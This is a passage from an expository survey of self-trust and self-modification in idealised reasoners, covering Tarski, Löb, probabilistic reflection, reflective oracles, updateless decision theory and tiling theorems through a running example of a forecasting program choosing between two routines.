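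She built an example with a stack of interpreters, each of which runs the one below. The rule for applying a function to its arguments is ordinary data, which a program can overwrite. Her policy requires each change to be a conservative extension, which means it may give results to programs that had none but must not alter existing results. One proposed change makes a number act as a function that multiplies, so (2 3 4), which used to be an error, gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof that this change is a conservative extension, so the gate lets it through. Another proposed change would double every numerical result. Because (+ 1 2) would then give 6, no valid proof exists, and the gate blocks the change before it can take effect.

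If each change is a conservative extension, and so preserves the results of the version before it, the version after a hundred changes still preserves the results of the original. The gate receives every proof before it admits a change, so nobody has to approve in advance the proofs that a successor will find later. Line 3 was needed for that advance approval. The Lean checker stays the same throughout, so people who trust it can rely on every change it has checked without requiring the system to prove that Lean is sound.

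The gate's policy can itself change, but only if the gate one level up in the stack approves. This resembles the series of theories in which each asserts the soundness of the one below. A change to the highest gate's policy would again need a judgement from outside. Amin leaves open how to reason about this kind of repeated reflection, and which combinations of system and gate can't work.

The forecasting program could use such a gate for many changes. It could add a method for a type of question it could never answer before, with a proof that its answers to all other questions stay the same. It could speed up its averaging, with a proof that the averages don't change. Replacing A with B fails the policy, because B is supposed to give different forecasts on questions that A already answers. A looser policy could accept B if there were a proof that its credences always lie between 0 and 1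 and that it never deletes its records, but neither property makes its forecasts more accurate than A's.

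## Holding beliefs about one's own beliefs without contradiction

Every standard of self-trust involves a credence about a credence. Total trust, for example, depends on what the program would believe if it learned that its later credence in H will be at least 0.9. The sentence X, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability", showed that a reasoner can't know all its own credences exactly, but left open how precisely it can know them.

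### Truth and credence in one language

Alfred Tarski proved in 1933 that a language strong enough for arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains what he required of a definition. For every sentence φ, it should imply

True('φ') if and only if φ

Here 'φ' is a name for φ, such as its code number. For example, "Brent is above $90" is true if and only if Brent is above $90. If a language could define such a predicate for its own sentences, Gödel's coding would give a sentence λ that is equivalent to "'λ' is not true". Substituting λ for φ would then make λ true if and only if it isn't, so the language cannot define such a predicate.

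Tarski defined truth for one language in a second, richer language, the metalanguage. Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a third language, and so on. A program that sorted its beliefs into levels like these could never state a belief about all of its beliefs at once.

Other logicians let sentences like λ be neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that these languages have no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and that many useful statements become undefined along with the paradoxes. *How to express self-referential probability* extends this approach to credences. For some sentences, its theory may establish only that the probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive, which doesn't help a program that has to bet on them.

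Credences cause the same problem as truth if the program knows them exactly. Let P(φ) be the program's actual credence in φ, and let P('φ') be the expression for that credence in the program's own language. X is then equivalent to "P('X') < 1/2". Exact self-knowledge means that whenever P(φ) is r, the program is certain that P('φ') = r. Every possible value of P(X) then leads to a contradiction.

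### Self-knowledge with a margin of error

In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that the contradiction disappears if the program's self-knowledge has a margin of error, however small. They replaced exact self-knowledge with a reflection scheme. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

If the program's credence in a rate cut is 0.62, it is certain that this credence lies between 0.61 and 0.63, between 0.6199 and 0.6201, and within every other interval around 0.62 with rational endpoints. But it doesn't have to be certain that the credence is exactly 0.62.

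The table applies the scheme to X.

| Suppose P(X) is | The program is then certain that P('X') is | P(X) must therefore be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | between 0.29 and 0.31 | 1, because X is certainly true |
| 0.7 | between 0.69 and 0.71 | 0, because X is certainly false |
| 0.5 | between 0.49 and 0.51, and in every narrower interval around 0.5 | anything from 0 to 1 |

If X is equivalent to "the program's credence in X is below 0.5", the only consistent credence for the program to have in X is 0.5. The program then knows its credence in X to any number of decimal places, but it gives even odds on whether that credence is just below 0.5. More generally, *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows that a sentence equivalent to "my credence in this sentence is below p" gets a credence of exactly p, for any p above 0 and up to 1.

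The scheme also has to hold for every other sentence at once, and the credences have to be coherent. Credences are coherent if there is a probability distribution over models, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, such that the credence in each sentence equals the probability of drawing a model in which it is true. Coherent credences therefore give 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ).

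The theorem is that for any consistent theory (such as ZFC, if it is consistent), there is a coherent assignment of credences that gives the theory's axioms credence 1 and satisfies the scheme for every sentence, including those that mention P. The proof has four steps.

1. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments that are certain of the axioms. Nothing yet connects the symbol P to any particular assignment.
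2. For each assignment Q in A, list every true statement of the form "Q's credence in φ is between a and b", but write P where the statement refers to Q. Let f(Q) be the set of assignments in A that are certain of everything on this list.
3. Show that f(Q) always has at least one member, because a model can interpret the symbol P as Q itself. Show also that any mixture of two members of f(Q) is a member, and that membership survives taking limits.
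4. Apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, by which some assignment must then be a member of its own set f. That assignment is certain of every statement on the list that describes it, which is what the scheme requires.

The table for X is a small version of this argument. The graph of the required credence against the supposed one is flat at 1 to the left of 0.5 and flat at 0 to the right, with a vertical line at 0.5 joining the two parts. This line crosses the diagonal, where the supposed and required credences are equal. If self-knowledge had to be exact, the required credence at 0.5 would be 0, so the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, and there would be no consistent credence.

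### What the theorem does not provide

The remaining error can make the program certain of something false about itself. Let G be the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below 1." If the program's credence in G were below 1, the scheme would make the program certain of that, and hence certain of G, so its credence would be 1, which is a contradiction. The credence is therefore 1, and the program is wrongly certain that it is below 1. The program is also certain that this credence is above 0.999 and above every other rational number below 1, so the error is smaller than any positive fraction. An error this small won't lose the program money when it trades oil futures, but the program's certainty that its credence is below 1 doesn't prove that the credence is below 1.

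A reasoner that satisfies the scheme also can't be certain that it does. If the program were certain that the scheme holds in general and that its own credences are coherent, it could reason as follows: "If my credence in X is below 1/2, I am certain that it is, so I am certain of X, and my credence in X is 1. That is a contradiction, so my credence in X is not below 1/2, and X is false." It would then give X a credence of 0, although the scheme requires 0.5. According to the walkthrough, nobody yet knew whether some weaker principle could capture the useful part of reflection while being both true of the program's credences and believed by the program. The forecasting program would want such a principle when it considers a successor, because the successor's credences have to be in order and the program has to believe that they are.

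No computer can calculate the assignment. If one could, it could go through every sentence of arithmetic in turn, each time adding either the sentence or its negation to a growing theory, and choosing one whose probability under the assignment, given the choices so far, wasn't too low. The result would be a computable, consistent theory that proves or disproves every sentence of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* concludes that any computable reasoner has to put some probability on inconsistent outcomes. A real program can therefore only approximate such credences, and the theorem doesn't show how.

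*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that the procrastination paradox also arises for an agent using this probabilistic logic, which can put off pressing the button for ever, just as a proof-based agent can. Coherence allows this because some models of arithmetic contain infinitely large "numbers" besides the ordinary ones. In such a model, the button can get pressed on a day with an infinitely large number, which no agent will ever reach. The program can therefore be certain that the button will get pressed some day and also certain, for each ordinary day, that it won't get pressed on that day.

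The same strange models arise for proof-based agents. Yudkowsky (2013) describes a theorem that if each theory in an infinite series proves the next one sound, all the theories in the series have only models with infinitely large numbers. An approach to truth that allows values between 0 and 1, and gives the liar sentence λ a value of 1/2, has a related flaw. According to *Infinitesimally False*, the philosopher Hartry Field called it the most successful theory so far but rejected it because Greg Restall had shown that a version with quantifiers must be ω-inconsistent. An ω-inconsistent theory proves a statement for each number separately and also proves that the statement fails for some number. *Infinitesimally False* calls the rejection too hasty. That may be right for a theory of truth, but a program that has to press a button on an actual day needs to avoid this flaw.

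### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Löb's theorem prevented the program from proving that B's future proofs would have true conclusions. Stuart Armstrong examined whether a program that relies on high credence instead of proof faces the same obstacle. The probabilistic version of the theorem would be that, for any threshold p above 0, if the program can prove "if my credence in φ is at least p, then φ is true", it can already prove φ.

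The sentence 0 = 1 is a counterexample to this version. The program can prove that 0 = 1 is false. Armstrong assumes that a program that proves a sentence can also prove that its credence in that sentence is as close to 1 as we like, and that it can prove that its credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The program can then prove that its credence in 0 = 1 is below 10%. The statement "my credence in 0 = 1 is at least 50%" is therefore provably false, and since a false statement implies anything, the program can prove "if my credence in 0 = 1 is at least 50%, then 0 = 1". But a consistent program never proves 0 = 1. Although the program can prove that its credence in 0 = 1 is low, a consistent formal theory can't prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1.

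The usual derivation of Löb's theorem fails for credences because it requires that if F proves φ, then F proves that it proves φ. A program can know only that its credence is *almost* as high as it actually is. Suppose the program can prove "if my credence in φ is at least 80%, then φ", and let L be the sentence "If my credence in this sentence is at least 90%, then φ." The derivation might then show that φ follows if the program's credence in L is at least 91%, but to prove L it would have to show that φ follows at 90% too. A smaller margin of error brings the 91% closer to 90% but never all the way, so the derivation can't prove L and then φ.

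Armstrong takes this to mean that identical probabilistic systems can trust one another to within an arbitrarily small margin. This removes an obstacle to trust but does not prove that trust is justified. The counterexample concerns a sentence that the program has already refuted, whereas the forecasting program needs to rely on B's conclusions about actions that A has never considered. The argument does not show that these conclusions will be right, or even that 99% of those B holds with 99% confidence will be. A and B are also not identical, because they weigh evidence differently. Armstrong's rules for reasoning about credences are assumptions he finds reasonable, and he acknowledges that using the result would require credences a computer can calculate.

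### Oracles that answer at random

A program can predict another program by running it. This fails if the other program is predicting the first one in the same way, because each simulation then contains a simulation of the other and neither finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this loop with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device.

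The device, called an oracle, receives a machine M and a number p. It must answer yes if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent.

Suppose traders wait for the forecasting program's answer to the question "Is Brent more likely than not to trade above $90?" They sell after a yes, which keeps the price below $90, and buy after a no, which pushes it above. If the program always gives the same answer, it is always wrong. Now suppose it passes on the answer of a reflective oracle. The oracle must answer yes exactly half the time, which makes the chance that Brent rises above $90 exactly 50%. If it answered yes more often, that chance would fall below 50%, and the oracle would have to answer no every time, which is a contradiction. If it answered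 yes less often, the chance would exceed 50%, and it would have to answer yes every time, which is also a contradiction. If the question were whether the chance exceeds 30%, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

The 50% holds only for someone who hasn't heard the answer, because the answer determines what the traders do. The oracle is consistent about what will happen on average, but the traders will make any yes or no it publishes wrong.

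Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist by applying the same kind of fixed-point argument to machines. They also show how an agent can use one to make decisions. Suppose that switching to B has an expected utility of 0.735 and staying with A has 0.70. The agent asks the oracle about a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the utilities from switching and staying. Averaged over possible outcomes, this probability is 0.5175. The oracle answers that it is above 0.5, so the agent switches. The agent needs to ask only one question, even if the two utilities depend on other agents that consult the same oracle about it.

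When several such agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other's definite choice, one of them would always want to change. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time, because the oracle answers at random when both choices are equally good.

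This doesn't mean that anyone can build the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at each answer that eventually settles on the right one. But the program generally can't detect when it has settled. The same paper describes the assumption that all the players use the same oracle as hard to justify. Two reflective oracles can differ on the questions that they are free to answer at random.

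Fallenstein and colleagues give a computable method for finding the oracle's answers to a finite set of questions. It works if the machines concerned call the oracle only on questions from the set and the number of calls is limited. The method turns the questions into a game and takes the answers from one of the game's equilibria. For ten questions and at most three oracle calls per machine, the game has 70 players. The forecasting program could in principle use this method for a small set of forecasts that influence one another, but not for everything it might ever believe about itself.

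### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

A Bayesian predictor starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a weight and adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the predictor gives any series of observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. If we score each forecast by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the predictor's total score never falls more than log₂(1/w) bits behind that of the true hypothesis, which is about 10 bits if w is 1/1,000. The bound requires the truth to be among the hypotheses, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth.

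Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor, meets this condition for every computable world. Its hypotheses are all possible programs, and shorter programs get more weight. But the predictor is not computable, so a world that contains it is not among its hypotheses. The weight w of such a world is 0, and the bound gives no guarantee. Fallenstein and colleagues suggested replacing ordinary programs with machines that can consult a reflective oracle. The predictor is then a machine of the same kind as its hypotheses and can model a world that contains it. They left the details to later work.

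Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop this idea for agents that act. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include the agent and how it learns, so they predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Given a grain of truth, these predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the future doesn't resemble the past. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a set of hypotheses that includes every computable universe and still contains a grain of truth when agents predict one another.

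Self-prediction also changes what the agents learn from their own choices. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical copies of an agent choose separately whether to cooperate. An agent will defect if it treats its choice as independent of its twin's, because defecting gives it a better outcome whatever the twin does. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe treat their own choice as evidence about the twin's, and so can justify cooperating. Groups of such agents converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's behaviour is the best response according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. If the forecasting program always keeps A, it can converge and still be wrong about how B would perform.

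*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) deals with prediction alone and considers models that cover only part of the data. For instance, a good rule for predicting a central bank's votes may give no information about the news between meetings. Earlier work by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even a very simple regularity of this kind. Some of its programs stop producing output without halting, so its probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Lattimore and colleagues showed that rescaling the probabilities fixes the failure for computable patterns. In the 2026 paper's version, the reflective oracle completes the probabilities so they add up to 1.

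The new argument depends on the predictor's ability to include itself in a hypothesis. It uses a comparison hypothesis that follows the partial model wherever that model makes a prediction and copies the predictor's own probabilities everywhere else. Because the predictor is an oracle machine, the comparison hypothesis is one too, and it has some positive weight w. The predictor and this hypothesis agree wherever the partial model makes no prediction, so the predictor's entire shortfall comes from the cases the model covers and is at most log₂(1/w) bits in total. So if the forecasting program were such a predictor, it could match a good rule about central banks without having to model everything else in the news.

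These results cover new evidence, not a change of algorithm. The predictor's world may contain programs that rewrite themselves, but the predictor always weighs its hypotheses by the same rule. To apply the results to a switch from A to B, we would have to treat both routines as parts of a world observed by some larger, fixed predictor. The forecasting program has no access to such a predictor.

### Estimates that stay open to revision

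The approaches so far follow the rules of probability exactly but are not computable. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) of the Alignment Research Center look for an efficient program that estimates a quantity from whatever arguments it has been given. This program, called a heuristic estimator, always gives a best guess, which a later argument can overturn. A proof checker, by contrast, gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof.

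The main rule is to treat two things as independent until an argument shows how they are related. A number near 10,000 has about a one-in-nine chance of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold for about one number in 85, so we should expect roughly one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The same reasoning wrongly implies that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime, when in fact one number in every such pair is even. A good estimator would change its answer after receiving that argument.

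Such an estimator might be able to trust itself where a proof system can't. Suppose that, after seeing a certain set of arguments, an estimator gives 0.4 to the sentence "After seeing those arguments, the estimator gives this sentence less than 0.5." Anyone can prove the sentence by running the estimator. If the estimator then receives this proof, it can raise its estimate to 1 without contradiction, because the sentence is about the estimate it gave before seeing the proof. The estimator could rely on its own output by default and abandon it when a better argument arrives, without assuming that its outputs are always right.

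This is only a conjecture. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, including that it respects proofs and ignores irrelevant arguments, but they know of no estimator with all six. None of the six concerns an estimator's judgements of its own reliability. A sentence about the estimate that the estimator will give after seeing *every* argument could also bring the paradox back. Christiano and colleagues also expect that a valid argument will sometimes make a good estimator's answer worse, for example when the estimator is given only one of two considerations that would have cancelled out. So even a program with such an estimator couldn't assume that more arguments would always bring its estimate closer to the truth.

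## Choosing whether to rewrite one's own decision procedure

The forecasting program could trust all its later beliefs and still have reason to change how it will later make decisions. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. Omega, a being that can perfectly predict the program, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the program for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the program $100, but only if the program would have paid after heads.

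Once the program has learned that the coin landed heads, paying only loses it $10, so a program that decides on its latest beliefs will refuse. Before the toss, however, a program that would pay has an expected gain of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10), while one that would refuse has an expected gain of zero. The program therefore has a reason to rewrite its decision rule, even though it expects its later belief about the coin to be correct. Total trust doesn't remove this reason, because its guarantee that delegating is worthwhile holds only when the payoffs don't depend on predictions of the program's choice.

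Threats raise the same problem. A promise to retaliate may prevent an attack, but retaliating after an attack harms the retaliator and prevents nothing. An agent that decides again at that point won't retaliate, so nobody believes its threat.

### Agents with no wish to rewrite themselves

An agent design tiles if an agent built to it has no wish to replace it with a different design. Demski and colleagues define tiling by way of trust between an agent now and the same agent later. The present agent trusts the later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify it, given a particular set of possible modifications. For an agent that maximises expected utility, this becomes an inequality:

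expected utility of any self-modifying action ≤ expected utility of the best other action

The inequality allows ties, so a tiling agent may still rewrite itself if it expects to lose nothing by doing so.

Maximising expected utility doesn't guarantee tiling, where an agent that could rewrite its decision procedure would choose to keep it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind an open box containing $1,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by their effects, takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is already in them. But if the agent can rewrite itself before the prediction, it will choose to become one that leaves the $1,000 behind.

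Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. It recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before finding out which situation it was in. Under the first version, UDT 1.0, an agent in situation o takes the action a with the highest value of

E[u | in situation o, I do a]

Here u is utility, and E is the expected value under the agent's original credences, from before it learned that it is in o. An agent that follows UDT 1.0 pays Omega, because paying has an expected value of $45 under those credences.

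Dai noticed that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second round. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing red in the other round, pressing red is worth $5q and pressing green is worth $10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above two-thirds and may get $5 instead of $10. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by choosing a whole policy at once, which assigns an action to every situation.

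Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators* that he lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling because results about probabilities seem strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. He also thinks maximising expected value describes agents better than requiring a proof of safety for every action.

### Two simple theorems

In their paper's first theorem, which is about UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues assume that every self-modifying action has a look-alike that has the same outward effects but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron instead of actually doing it. Every policy that includes self-modification therefore has a counterpart in which the agent uses the look-alike and later chooses to do whatever the modification would have made it do.

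The fairness assumption is that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. An agent's payoff can depend on whether it walks east, but not on whether it is written in C++. A policy that includes self-modification is therefore no better than its counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modifying, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers it.

This assumption excludes one of the most common reasons for rewriting a program, which is to make it more efficient. The forecasting program may have reason to save electricity by using faster code to average its estimates, even though it has no reason to change its decisions.

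Demski and colleagues have a different complaint about the theorem, which is that UDT 1.1 makes every choice in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust a decision it hasn't made yet. UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it deals with one situation at a time, but an agent that follows it may want to rewrite itself. For example, the agent with the two buttons would choose to press green and force itself to press green in the other round, for a guaranteed $10.

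The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it, considered alone, also looks at least as good as the one the agent's policy recommends. By fairness, the counterpart of the agent's policy is as good as the policy itself, so each of its actions must look at least as good as the agent's own. Since none of the counterpart's actions is self-modifying, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to self-modify. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only through a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

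### Trusting a choice that one can't predict

The third theorem requires the agent to reason about its own decision procedure. Its conclusion is also that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, but it uses five different assumptions.

- **Limited self-modification.** A rewrite fixes the agent's action in exactly one other situation, and the action it fixes is not another rewrite.
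- **Fine-grained fairness.** A rewrite is worth the same as its look-alike would be if the agent were going to take the fixed action anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Consider the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later. The agent must value "whichever later action belongs to the best pair" at least as highly as it values that action when it is named.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
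- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it needn't know which action UDT 1.0 will select.

Suppose the forecasting program will have to buy or sell oil futures on Friday. Today it can carry on as usual or install a rule that forces it to buy. It values carrying on and then buying at 0.65, and carrying on and then selling at 0.50. But it values carrying on and then doing whatever it chooses on Friday at only 0.60. The table shows the steps of the proof, from the value of the rewrite to the value of carrying on.

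| What the program supposes | Value | Relation to the line above |
|---|---|---|
| It installs the rule today | 0.65 | |
| It carries on today and buys on Friday | 0.65 | Equal, by fine-grained fairness |
| It takes the best pair of actions, named one by one | 0.65 | At least as high, because no pair beats the best pair |
| It carries on, and on Friday takes whichever action belongs to the best pair | 0.60 | Should be at least as high, by faith in joint argmax, but is lower |
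| It carries on, and on Friday takes whichever action UDT 1.0 selects | 0.60 | Equal, by action coordination |
| It carries on today | 0.60 | Equal, by knowledge of the decision procedure |

If all five assumptions held, the value on each line would be at least as high as the value on the line above it, so carrying on would be worth at least as much as the rewrite. In this case, the assumption of faith in joint argmax fails, and the program assigns a higher value to installing the rule.

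The program might arrive at 0.60 because it can predict that it will take the action with the higher expected utility but hasn't yet computed which one that is. If it assigns a two-thirds probability to buying, "whatever I choose" is worth two-thirds of 0.65 plus one-third of 0.50, or 0.60. If Friday's calculation gives the same values as today's, the program will buy anyway and the rule will gain it nothing. It rates the rule higher only because it is uncertain which action its own calculation will favor. If it expected to discover something useful by Friday, it might value "whatever I choose" at 0.70 and leave the decision open.

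If the program knew its own values to within a small margin of error, it could be sure that it prefers buying. Demski and colleagues suggest reworking their theorem within the reflection scheme of Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, which provides that kind of self-knowledge. They concede that the result would still be unrealistic because the scheme is not computable.

They also have doubts about the assumption of faith in joint argmax. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, which comes close to requiring the agent to predict its own choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and unreviewed note from 2026, shows that a shortfall of 0.05 in this assumption weakens the theorem by at most 0.05. However, its argument that learning removes the shortfall seems to rely on values for pairs of actions that the agent may never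 have tried.

Demski and colleagues call the limit on self-modification severe. They expect that later work can loosen it considerably but not remove it for learning agents, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues for different reasons that reliable checks on self-modification need bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals.

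UDT also relies on the agent's original credences. If the agent is a logical inductor, which improves its credences as it computes, its early credences can be almost anything, so the commitments it would have made at the start are a poor guide. Demski and colleagues want a version that acts on later information whenever that is advantageous. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should pay as long as its estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, the estimate is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. But if Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do after every possible set of practice tosses, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to get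 the same behaviour when the new information comes from computation.

The third theorem treats rewrites as a separate kind of action that always works as intended. In the later *Communication & Trust* (2025), the agent assigns some probability to every action disrupting its computation. In his *understanding trust project update* of January 2026, Demski describes the paper as an incremental improvement. His MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, describes a further project on when one logical inductor should trust another.

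### Trusting oneself for a fixed number of days

Sam Eisenstat proved a tiling result, which Demski calls "limited" in *Seeking Collaborators*, for agents that use a logical inductor. Each day, Eisenstat's agent takes action 0 or action 1. A computable function assigns a utility to every infinite sequence of actions, and enough early actions determine that utility to any desired accuracy. The inductor estimates the utility of taking each action today, assuming the agent will make its own choices afterwards, and the agent takes the action with the higher estimate. Later actions affect the total less and less, so the theorem rescales utility each day to keep the differences from shrinking to zero.

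The theorem compares the agent's own choices with those of a rival procedure, R. For the theorem to apply, a fast program must be able to work out R's actions in advance without consulting the inductor's credences. In the long run, the agent doesn't expect to gain by following R for a fixed number of days instead of choosing for itself.

The main assumption resembles faith in joint argmax. In the long run, the inductor must assign "I choose for myself today" the same value as the action the agent will actually take. This must also hold if we suppose that something else dictated the agent's actions for up to the last c days. If c is 10, the assumption must cover 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such histories. The proof then extends the agent's trust one day at a time.

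1. By the assumption, choosing for itself today is worth as much to the agent as the action it will take. The agent takes the action with the higher estimate, so this is worth at least as much as R's action. The agent therefore doesn't expect to gain by following R for one day.
2. Suppose the agent doesn't expect to gain by following R for k days and then choosing for itself. By a theorem about logical inductors, its estimate for this plan is, in the long run, what it now expects its estimate to be after those k days.
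3. On the supposition that R dictated those k days, the later agent is in the position described in step 1. It doesn't expect to gain by following R for one more day.
4. Today's expectations preserve this inequality, so following R for k + 1 days is no better than following it for k days. By step 2, it is no better than never following R.

All these relations hold only in the limit, with errors that shrink over time. The argument stops at about c days because the assumption doesn't cover longer periods of dictated actions. Letting c grow with time may not help, because each longer period needs its own approximate equality, and the inductor may learn these too slowly. For example, if the nth equality took 2ⁿ days to become accurate, only nine would be accurate by day 1,000.

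A slight doubt about each day can also undermine a long plan. If an agent is 99% sure of keeping to a plan on any given day, it should be only about 37% sure of keeping to it for 100 days. If the plan pays off only on the last day, the agent might reasonably prefer to bind itself at the start.

The restriction on R is just as serious for the forecasting program. Step 3 replaces "whatever R does" with a definite list of actions, and the agent can't make that replacement if R reacts to events or to the inductor's credences. Routine B reads the news every day, so the theorem doesn't cover the choice between A and B.

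### Rewrites that the agent never tries

A program that underestimates an untried rewrite may never correct the mistake. Suppose the forecasting program trades on its own forecasts and earns an average reward of 0.60 a day with A. It estimates that B would earn 0.50, but B would actually earn 0.70. The program therefore never switches to B and never gets the results that would correct its estimate. If it overestimated B instead, it would switch, observe lower earnings and switch back, provided that B kept the ability to do so.

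Logical inductors become accurate about the consequences of what they usually do, but they may stay wrong about the consequences of what they rarely or never do. This is the main obstacle to more general tiling results, because an agent rarely rewrites its own code and the consequences of doing so may continue indefinitely.

Eisenstat's agent partly escapes this problem because it has an explicit formula for its utility, so it can calculate what would have happened if it had acted differently. But the assumption about dictated histories still requires it to make good judgments after days when it didn't choose its own actions. A program that only publishes forecasts has a similar advantage, since it can run B alongside A and score both on the same questions. A program whose trades move the market can't compare them this way, because a record of what B would have bought doesn't show how the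 price would have responded.

The explicit formula can't represent a predictor. When the agent recalculates Newcomb's problem with a different choice, the contents of the closed box stay the same, so the agent learns to take both boxes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of case that motivates UDT.

Without a formula, the agent could estimate the utility of a series of actions by conditioning on taking them. But any particular long series has a tiny probability, and conditioning divides by that probability, which magnifies errors. If the series has a probability of one in a million, an error of one in a million in the joint probability of the series and a good outcome can move the estimate from 0 to 1.

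Two other obstacles are easier to describe.

- **Hostile environments.** Suppose the environment simulates the agent and gives it nothing for the action it is going to take, but rewards the other action. The agent then values "whatever I choose" at 0. It can't predict its own choice, so it values each named action at about 0.5, and Eisenstat's assumption fails. If the environment will go on simulating the old version after a rewrite, the agent has good reason to rewrite itself.
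- **Forgetting.** If the later agent no longer remembers that R dictated some of its actions, it will judge its situation as if it had chosen them itself. Its opinion is then no longer a safe guide for the present agent, which knows more. Talbott's forgotten spaghetti dinner causes trouble for the reflection principle in the same way.

### Testing hypotheses by following them

An agent can get feedback on unfamiliar actions by making itself try them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The agent observes only the reward for the option it chooses, and the theory doesn't define rewards for the others. For each decision, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each with a recommended option and a promised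 reward. A rational agent of this kind meets two conditions.

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, in these tests, the total shortfall between promises and rewards grows without limit.

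For example, suppose that one option pays a remote binary digit of π and the other pays a sure amount that alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. The hypothesis "take the sure amount" promises exactly that amount and never falls short, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high. The hypothesis "take the digit" can promise 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, it will earn about 0.5 when it tests this hypothesis, so its estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. The estimates therefore average at least 0.6 in the long run, and since the agent can't keep overestimating, its rewards must as well. Always taking the same option would average only 0.5, so the agent has to take the digit when the sure amount is 0.3 and the sure amount when it is 0.7.

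Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by auctioning each decision among the hypotheses. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays the reward it predicted and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its current wealth, so those that overestimate their rewards lose influence. Small regular allowances eventually let them bid again. The agent needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

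The agent that Oesterheld and colleagues describe can also cope with a hostile environment. Suppose one option gives a certain reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that always knew the value of both options and took the better one would contradict itself. Their agent instead learns that it gets 0 whenever it chooses the second option, and settles on the first.

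The theory doesn't deal with self-modification, and applying it to rewrites raises two problems. Repeated testing requires the agent to return to its old state after each test, but a rewrite that deletes the old program allows only one test. The agent also considers only the reward for its present decision. Suppose the forecasting program would miss a day's trading to install B, but every later reward would rise from 0.60 to 0.70. A truthful hypothesis can promise only zero reward for the day of the installation, so the agent has no reason to install B, even though the higher rewards would make up for the lost day within a week.

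### How small errors can grow

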